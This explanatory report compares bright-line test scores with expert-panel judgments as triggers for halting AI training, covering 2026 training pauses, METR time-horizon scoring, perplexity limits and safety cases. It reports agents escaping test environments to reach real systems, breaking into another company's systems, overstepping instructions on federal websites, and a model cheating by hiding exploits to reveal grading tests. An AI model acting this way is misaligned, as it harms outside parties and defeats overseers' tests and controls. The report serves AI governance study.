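# Bright-line test scores or expert judgment as the trigger for halting AI training

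## What a halt trigger is, and what has stopped AI training so far

A halt trigger is a condition that obliges an AI developer, or a group of developers bound by a common agreement, to stop training a model. Any promise to halt dangerous training needs one to establish when developers must stop. There are two basic designs. A bright line is a test score fixed in advance, and training halts with no further decision when a model crosses it. A panel finding is a judgment by appointed experts, after weighing all the evidence, that a model is too dangerous to train further.

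Both designs can be wrong in two ways. Training may continue even though the model is past the danger level (a missed crossing), or stop even though the model is below it (a false halt). Both can also be gamed, which here means changing a score, or the evidence behind a finding, without changing the danger.

### How developers train a model, and where they can stop

Developers build a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding an obscure fact, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, describes RL as a method for honing a model's reasoning skills. Models also commonly run code and use tools during this stage.

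Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run at almost any point without wasting the work done. Testers can evaluate these copies, and in 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of its o1 model from different stages of training. A halt can therefore come before pretraining starts, at a saved copy partway through, between pretraining and RL, or during RL. It can also come at release, but by then the developer can already use the model internally, and it can be stolen.

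Testers can learn different things at different stages of training. Before pretraining begins, there is no model to test, so a trigger has to rest on something else, such as the planned size of the run, the behaviour of the previous model or the state of the developer's security. Throughout pretraining, testers can track the model's prediction error. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, such as attack a network or carry out research. It usually needs a model that already follows instructions. It also needs a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions through which the model takes the test.

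### Four steps from test to halt

Going from a test to a stopped training run takes four steps. First, someone gathers evidence. Second, someone makes a finding about what it means, for instance that the model can break into well-defended systems unaided. Third, someone decides that this finding calls for a halt. The fourth step is the consequence, meaning which runs stop, for how long, and what must be true before they restart.

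With a bright line, the parties settle the finding and the decision beforehand by choosing the test and the number, whereas a panel makes both after the evidence is in. Either approach still needs evidence and a consequence, and the consequence can be elaborate. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer would pause certain work whenever its model failed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Other developers would be told of the result and pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after analysing the capability, adding precautions and meeting set safety thresholds. This scheme is close to a bright line, but it would need a numerical definition of "fails" to be one.

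Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a trigger near the other end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said he believes AI can be built safely, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger there is a change of mind at the company. A common arrangement between the two ends is easy to mistake for a bright line because the developer writes down in advance what it will do if it finds a model dangerous, but it still relies on judgment to decide whether the model is dangerous.

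### What a threshold can measure

Every threshold relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) separates thresholds on training compute, capability and risk. The events of 2026 make it useful to add a fourth type, based on observed behaviour.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, unlike the measures used for other kinds of threshold, but compute is a crude guide to what the resulting model can do.

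*Capability* thresholds concern what the model can do. Schuett and colleagues define them to also cover whether safeguards are adequate, so a highly capable model may pass if its safeguards are strong. They reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One of their examples, from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. A red line like this is described only in words, so someone must still choose a test and a score for it before it becomes a bright line.

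*Risk* thresholds, which nuclear and aviation regulators use, are based on the probability and severity of harm. They come closest to what people worry about, but there is no reliable way to estimate either quantity for AI.

*Behaviour* is what a model has actually done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule based on it. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is perhaps the closest thing to an automatic trigger in use at a large developer, since the default is to stop and there is a deadline. But the rule applies to a particular activity and is little help in judging whether the model as a whole is too dangerous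 to train.

Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts on such thresholds. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation asked six open questions and received responses from 45 people.

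Experts' support for halting development depended on how the statement was worded. They agreed that developers should pause when a model crosses a red line (mean 1.27), and less strongly that they should pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are out of reach (0.83). The mean fell to 0.50 for the simpler statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses, and only one of the 98 statements divided respondents more. On average, respondents were neutral on whether a risk threshold should be a strict rule for deployment (0.00), mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates. Support for expressing thresholds in numbers was moderate (0.62), and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

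Experts supported stopping much more than they supported stopping automatically. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54), and that companies should not set them alone (−1.43 for the statement that they should). They also favoured testing before deployment (1.46) over testing during training (0.83), but a halt trigger needs tests during training, because a test at the end comes too late to stop it.

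People disagreed most about compute. Experts agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). Respondents from private companies leaned against using it only to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). In the public consultation, 25 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 warned that compute thresholds go out of date.

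Schuett and colleagues concede they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questionnaire may have biased respondents towards them. The answers also date from 2024, before any of the pauses below.

### The pauses of 2026

Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped or postponed training in 2026. There were four episodes.

The first pause followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that pursue a task through many steps with tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. A second cause for a pause came on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities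 in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra meets it.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted a large RL run on August 28, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

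OpenAI wrote that it based its August 7 conclusion on test results "in addition to expert assessments", so people made the finding, with scores as part of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, then required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. This is the intermediate arrangement described above, in which the finding is left to human judgment but the consequence is written in advance. No such rule seems to have required the measures taken straight after the Hugging Face break-in.

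OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20 involving one agent, whose training task required it to identify a person using an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run and decided not to resume it. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as it announced on September 25. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business daily 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running.

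Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts from the escape; the public announcement came six days before the restart.

Accounts of the cause differ slightly. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites. In its own report, OpenAI points to the September 20 escape. On either account, the trigger was behaviour rather than a test score. The company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) had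 assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A written assumption like this could serve as a fairly clear halt trigger if a developer promised in advance to stop when it proved false. OpenAI does not appear to have made that promise; it says it "subsequently decided" on the wider pause. It also left the restart to judgment, planning to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

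Anthropic's summer pause is the least well documented. In July and August the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had escaped a misconfigured test environment and reached real outside systems. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by freezing the configuration of some RL training environments, pausing non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Anthropic's August 31 post describes the pause in higher-risk RL environments as several weeks long. Again people reacted to incidents, and there is no sign that a score agreed beforehand triggered the pause.

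The fourth episode was a postponement and did not stop a running job. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment with human values. No incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but it has not published a measure for deciding whether it is satisfied.

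Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It grants that some delay probably happened, because the company had already disclosed one in its October 26 share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The complaint about checking seems fair, and it applies beyond Anthropic. After OpenAI's autumn overhaul, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified the fixes to vulnerabilities they had reported, according to The Straits Times.

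In none of the four cases did training stop because a model crossed a numerical threshold agreed in advance. The people who decided worked for the companies whose training was at stake, and no appointed body of outsiders made a finding, so the cases don't count in favour of expert panels either. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a Georgetown University research centre, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that the companies are improvising and that each weighs the evidence a little differently.

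### Whether any binding rule halts training on a score

No law appears to require a halt to AI training. Crossing the EU's compute threshold gives the developer extra duties but does not stop the training run. A US executive order, since rescinded, attached requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that recent US state laws require companies to describe and publish their safety practices. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, claims that no US statute even mentions frontier training runs or capability caps. This claim is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the rest. The evidence is even thinner outside the United States and the EU.

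American officials have restricted the release of AI models, but not their training. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials determined that its capabilities were similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. Here too, people made the judgment, with few published rules.

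Developers have started to ask for firmer limits. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, in his November essay, called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the plan still lacks a defined safety milestone and anyone to verify it.

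## What a bright line must specify before it can halt a training run

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, and eight of them promised to halt development under some condition, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. Few of the conditions contain a number. Meta, for example, will stop if it judges that a model has reached the company's critical risk threshold and that it cannot mitigate the risk. xAI does set numbers, but they govern release. A model has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

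Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about major steps such as pausing development.

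To turn a promise like this into a bright line, the parties have to settle in advance everything that could change the score or the response to it. At a minimum, they need to fix:

- the test itself, including who keeps its contents secret and who may correct a faulty task
- the harness through which the model takes it
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the best attempt or the average counts
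- how much compute the model may spend on an attempt
- how to score an attempt in which the model cheats, for instance by finding the answer key
- the statistical rule, since every score has an uncertainty interval and training could halt when the best estimate crosses the line, when the top of the interval does, or only when the bottom does
- what happens if the test gives no usable reading
- who runs the test, and what access the developer must give them
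- how often they run it, and on which saved copies of the model
- which activity stops, and what allows it to start again.

### One model, two harnesses

A bright line must specify the test harness, because the harness alone can decide whether a run halts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. A line at 80% would have halted Astra's training only if the test had used the Provider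 Adapter harness.

A bright line must also specify the compute allowance. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum setting, so more effort does not reliably produce a higher score. With OpenAI's features, it never scored below 96.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI switched on the same two features. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Such details are easy to miss. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had itself run, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6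 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, but a halt trigger must be based on one of them. The higher score seems the better guide to danger, because the developer and anyone who steals the model can use the better harness. Harnesses improve, though, so a model could be below the line in March and over it in September with no further training. Naming one fixed harness avoids this, but its score will increasingly understate what the model can do.

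### Two months of work as the line

A proposal posted online in 2026 would halt training when an independent body, using METR's method, finds that a model's 50% time horizon exceeds two months. The author chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long to produce a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept, but concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, counts a month as 167 working hours, so the line would be about 330 hours.

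METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its horizons on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. The professionals start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project would probably be faster.

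METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness. It runs the model on the main suite six independent times per task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers check for cheating, and the human reviewers settle the final scores.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that simplifies to:

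p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β to the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that has many similar tasks in the suite. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. To calculate the uncertainty interval, METR resamples the tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

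When a model has a two-hour horizon, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from even. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of 50% greatly affects when training would halt. By the same formula, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β at 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, this is about a tenth of h. If the proposal required 80% success on two-month tasks, training would continue until the 50% horizon reached about 20 months.

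### GPT-5.6 Sol under the two-month line

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

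METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Applying the two-month line to each gives different verdicts:

| Scoring of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Halt if the best estimate reaches 330 hours? | Halt if the top of the interval does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | No | Yes |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Unclear | Almost certainly |

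Under METR's standard rule for attempts that involve cheating, training continues whichever statistical rule the parties have chosen. If METR discards those attempts, the statistical rule determines whether training halts, because the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. If cheating counts as success, even the best estimate may be past the line.

These differences amount to many months. The proposal assumes that horizons double about every 3.5 months. At that pace, a developer whose model measures 11.3 hours would reach the line in about 17 months. At 71 hours it would take about eight months, and at 270 hours about one month. Moving the line from two months of work to four would delay the halt by only another 3.5 months. Anyone negotiating such an agreement should probably spend more time on how to treat cheating than on where to set the line.

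There is no obviously correct way to score attempts in which a model cheats. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work, but it gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, and breaking out of a test takes some skill too. Counting them as successes credits the model with long projects it never carried out. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the wording of the instructions, so the agreement would have to specify that wording as well.

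METR considered none of the three readings robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is the kind of expert judgment that a bright line is supposed to make unnecessary.

The tasks in the test suite are also too short for this line. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 in January, but none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. The proposed line of 330 hours, or about two months of work, is eleven times the length of the longest task. A reading that high would be entirely extrapolated, because no tester would have observed the model on a task close to that long.

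Building longer tasks would be slow and expensive, since each would need experts who could spend two months on it. It is also unclear what the result would mean. One of the method's main authors, in a January post on its limitations (METR (2026)), calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. According to the same post, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a model with a two-month horizon in one field can have a much shorter one in another.

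Changes in the analysis can also change the measured horizon. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Excluding publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent results by up to 35%. The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction.

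None of this matters much for METR's main purpose of following a trend over several years. But a factor of two moves the date of a halt by 3.5 months in either direction. The parties could freeze the method when they sign, but doing so in February 2026 would have locked in the mistake that METR fixed in March. If they allow corrections, they have to say who makes them.

METR would also have to work differently. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR describes its coverage as incomplete. In May, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a halt trigger needs tests of saved copies during training and a rule for whether the run continues during testing. Its independence is also limited, since OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood the review as a check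 for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A limit on prediction error

Pachocki's proposal of November 22 would avoid several of these problems. It relies on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, so there are no tools to choose and no tasks to cheat on. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is:

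log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A lower number means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of this number.

In the post on OpenAI's website, Pachocki matches scores with abilities. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could converse fluently. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a typical probability of about 50%, but says he doesn't know what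 they will be.

He proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, not a proposed limit. The proposal leaves most of the specification open and, as PYMNTS notes, sets no first limit and no date.

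Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, and his critics have mostly developed the same points further. One is that scores from different developers are hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other developers have different data and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models on a standard text and found that tokenization could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. That shift would change log-perplexity by about 0.2, more than the gap between GPT-4 and the model that started solving open problems in mathematics.

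Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. In a statement that the newsletter thezvi reproduces, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because OpenAI let it use the same test set and both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, which measures prediction error against the length of the raw text and so does not depend on the tokenizer. An agreement would still need a shared text that no developer has trained on, and someone to look after it.

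Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki's own statement that the link was not at all clear beforehand supports this. Any particular limit is therefore hard to justify, because negotiators can't determine which score corresponds to a given danger. They would have to pick a score somewhat short of the point where they fear something bad might appear.

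Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* argues mathematically for caution in using perplexity to choose between models. It proves that if a model of a common type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model may not predict correctly. This seems less of a problem for a halt trigger, which would average over a large body of real text and would not need to choose between two similar models.

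The third weakness, that perplexity misses progress after pretraining, is much more serious. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning increases capabilities drastically without lowering the score. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2, despite its added capabilities. It would also fail to stop all training, because a developer could halt pretraining at the limit and continue with RL, which would make the model more dangerous without changing the score.

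Pachocki's last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity can't reach zero. As models approach that floor, a smaller improvement in the score will mean a larger gain in ability. His next window is only 0.02 wide, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 0.08 apart, so small measurement errors would matter more and more. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

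Some people who measure AI professionally also support the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure it was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone, because developers are learning to get more out of the same amount of compute. Thezvi adds that the scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is already informative. That is a good reason to publish the scores, but a weaker argument for a common limit, which requires a given score to mean the same thing at every company.

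OpenAI doesn't seem to have a purely mechanical rule in mind. A statement that was on its website by November 30 calls perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds. It says the criteria for going past the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

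### A company that tied a halt to benchmark scores

At least one developer has promised to halt development based on benchmark scores. Magic, which builds AI for programming, adopted an AGI Readiness Policy, apparently in 2024 and with a public coding benchmark as the test. METR's comparison of safety policies quotes the central clause: if Magic's models exceeded the benchmark thresholds before the company had developed adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it would halt further development until those tests were ready.

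Magic's policy came closer to a bright line than most company policies, since a benchmark score would start the process. But crossing the threshold would halt development only if the company's dangerous-capability tests were not ready, and Magic itself would decide whether they were "adequate". Under a second clause, if the tests showed that the risk in an area such as cyberattacks had passed a "red-line", Magic would adopt safety measures, which in the worst case include delaying or pausing development until it had mitigated or contained the dangerous capability. This clause could halt development even once the tests were ready, but Magic would have to judge whether the case was bad enough.

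METR still listed the policy in December 2025. Magic does not appear to have announced a halt under it, or said whether its models have crossed the thresholds. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* states that the company's goal is to build the best model for coding and autonomous AI research, so the policy still covers the kind of work Magic does. The policy is nearly worthless as a test of bright lines, because outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds constrained Magic or its models never reached them.

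### How much judgment a mechanical trigger removes

The people who draft a bright line have to make many judgments before they have seen the model, including how dangerous a two-month horizon would be, which harness is fair and how to score cheating. It helps that they don't know whose model their choices will stop, but they also know less about what can go wrong. Someone drafting the two-month rule early in 2026 would probably have treated cheating as a detail and copied METR's standard way of scoring it. By June, the choice of how to score cheating was changing the measured horizon by a factor of more than 20.

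Other judgments have to wait until the test is run, because they depend on what happens in it. METR's reviewers have to look at suspicious attempts and decide which were cheating. Its researchers have to repair broken tasks and check that the model had enough room to finish. Measuring perplexity requires less judgment, but someone still has to decide whether the test text has leaked into the training data, and whether monitoring has improved enough for training to go past the limit.

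A bright line removes only the judgment of whether to continue training after a valid score crosses it. This gain is narrow but important, because the developer has the most at stake in that decision. A developer that wants to continue can still dispute whether the score is valid. The parties could largely prevent it from using such disputes to keep training by making a halt the default whenever testers cannot produce a score they stand behind. Under that rule, METR's June evaluation would have halted further training of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR did not think the model was close to automating AI research.

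## What an expert panel's overall finding rests on

An agreement to halt training "if experts find the model too dangerous" is as incomplete as one to halt it "if the model scores too high". The parties still have to settle what question the panel answers, what evidence it may use, who sits on it, how it combines its members' views, how many votes a finding requires, and what reasons it must publish.

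A panel's finding can depend on how its question is worded. "Is this model too dangerous to train further?" asks both what the model can do and how much risk to accept. A specialist in cyberattacks can answer the first part but has no special authority over the second. The parties can separate the two by asking the panel only whether the model has a stated capability and writing down the consequence in advance. They also have to decide what the panel must prove, because when the evidence is thin, a panel that must show the model has the capability will let training continue, while one that must rule it out will halt training.

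A voting rule that makes a panel less likely to miss a dangerous model also makes it more likely to halt training on a safe one. Suppose three reviewers examine a model that is past the danger level, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking the danger. If one vote is enough to stop the run, training continues only when all three overlook the danger, which happens 2.7% of the time. If stopping takes two votes, training continues 21.6% of the time. Now suppose the model is safe, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake. The panel halts the run 27.1% of the time if one vote is enough, and 2.8% of the time if it takes two. These figures assume that the reviewers err independently. Colleagues who read the same evidence won't, so the difference between the rules is probably smaller.

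In an unstructured judgment, people read the evidence and discuss it, and then someone senior announces a conclusion. In a structured judgment, the organisers fix the six parts beforehand, collect each member's view before any discussion, and combine the views by a stated rule. The members still use their judgment, but outsiders can check how the panel got from the evidence to its finding and whether it held different developers to the same standard.

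### Two ways to combine expert views

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone and in writing, usually with a number and a reason. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The result is usually the median of the final answers.

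Anonymity lets a junior specialist contradict a famous one, and nobody has to defend an earlier position in public. But answers can also converge because people drift towards the middle without learning anything. For a halt trigger, the remaining disagreement may matter as much as the median. If most of a panel puts the chance of danger at 5% and two specialists put it at 60%, someone should find out why.

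Delphi normally counts every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert judges the true answer to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then in the long run 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

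Cooke's method then compares these expected proportions, p, with the observed ones, s:

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score for N questions is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't gain weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

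Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, then estimate how many of 20 well-defended computer systems a model could break into unaided. Under the agreement, training halts if their combined probability that the model could break into more than ten exceeds 50%.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the low value, from low to middle, from middle to high, and above the high value | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
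| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information (assumed) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |
| Probability of "more than ten" | 30% | 80% |

A simple average gives 55%, which halts training, but Cooke's weights give 39%, which lets it continue. The weighted figure is lower because Expert B's narrow ranges missed the true answer on four of the ten test questions, which reduced B's weight. Ten questions are too few to settle a case this close, because if just one of those four answers had fallen between B's middle and high values, B's calibration would have risen to 0.31 and the combined probability to just over 50%.

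The test questions also have to resemble the question the panel will answer. Organisers could ask experts to predict the results of AI evaluations that testers have run but not yet published. That would show who understands capability scores, but not who can recognise a model that is too dangerous to train, because nobody has a list of past models with verified answers to that question.

### Safety cases as the document a panel judges

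A panel that has to collect its own evidence will depend on what the developer shows it. In a safety case, the developer must argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and define them in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training.

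For a training run, the top claim might be that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the model cannot reach the live internet, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that training has not rewarded the model for trying. Each needs its own evidence. The panel then looks for the weakest claim, which is more manageable than forming an overall impression. The September 20 escape at OpenAI disproved a claim about internet access. Anthropic says in its sketches of safety cases that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

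Eight days after that escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

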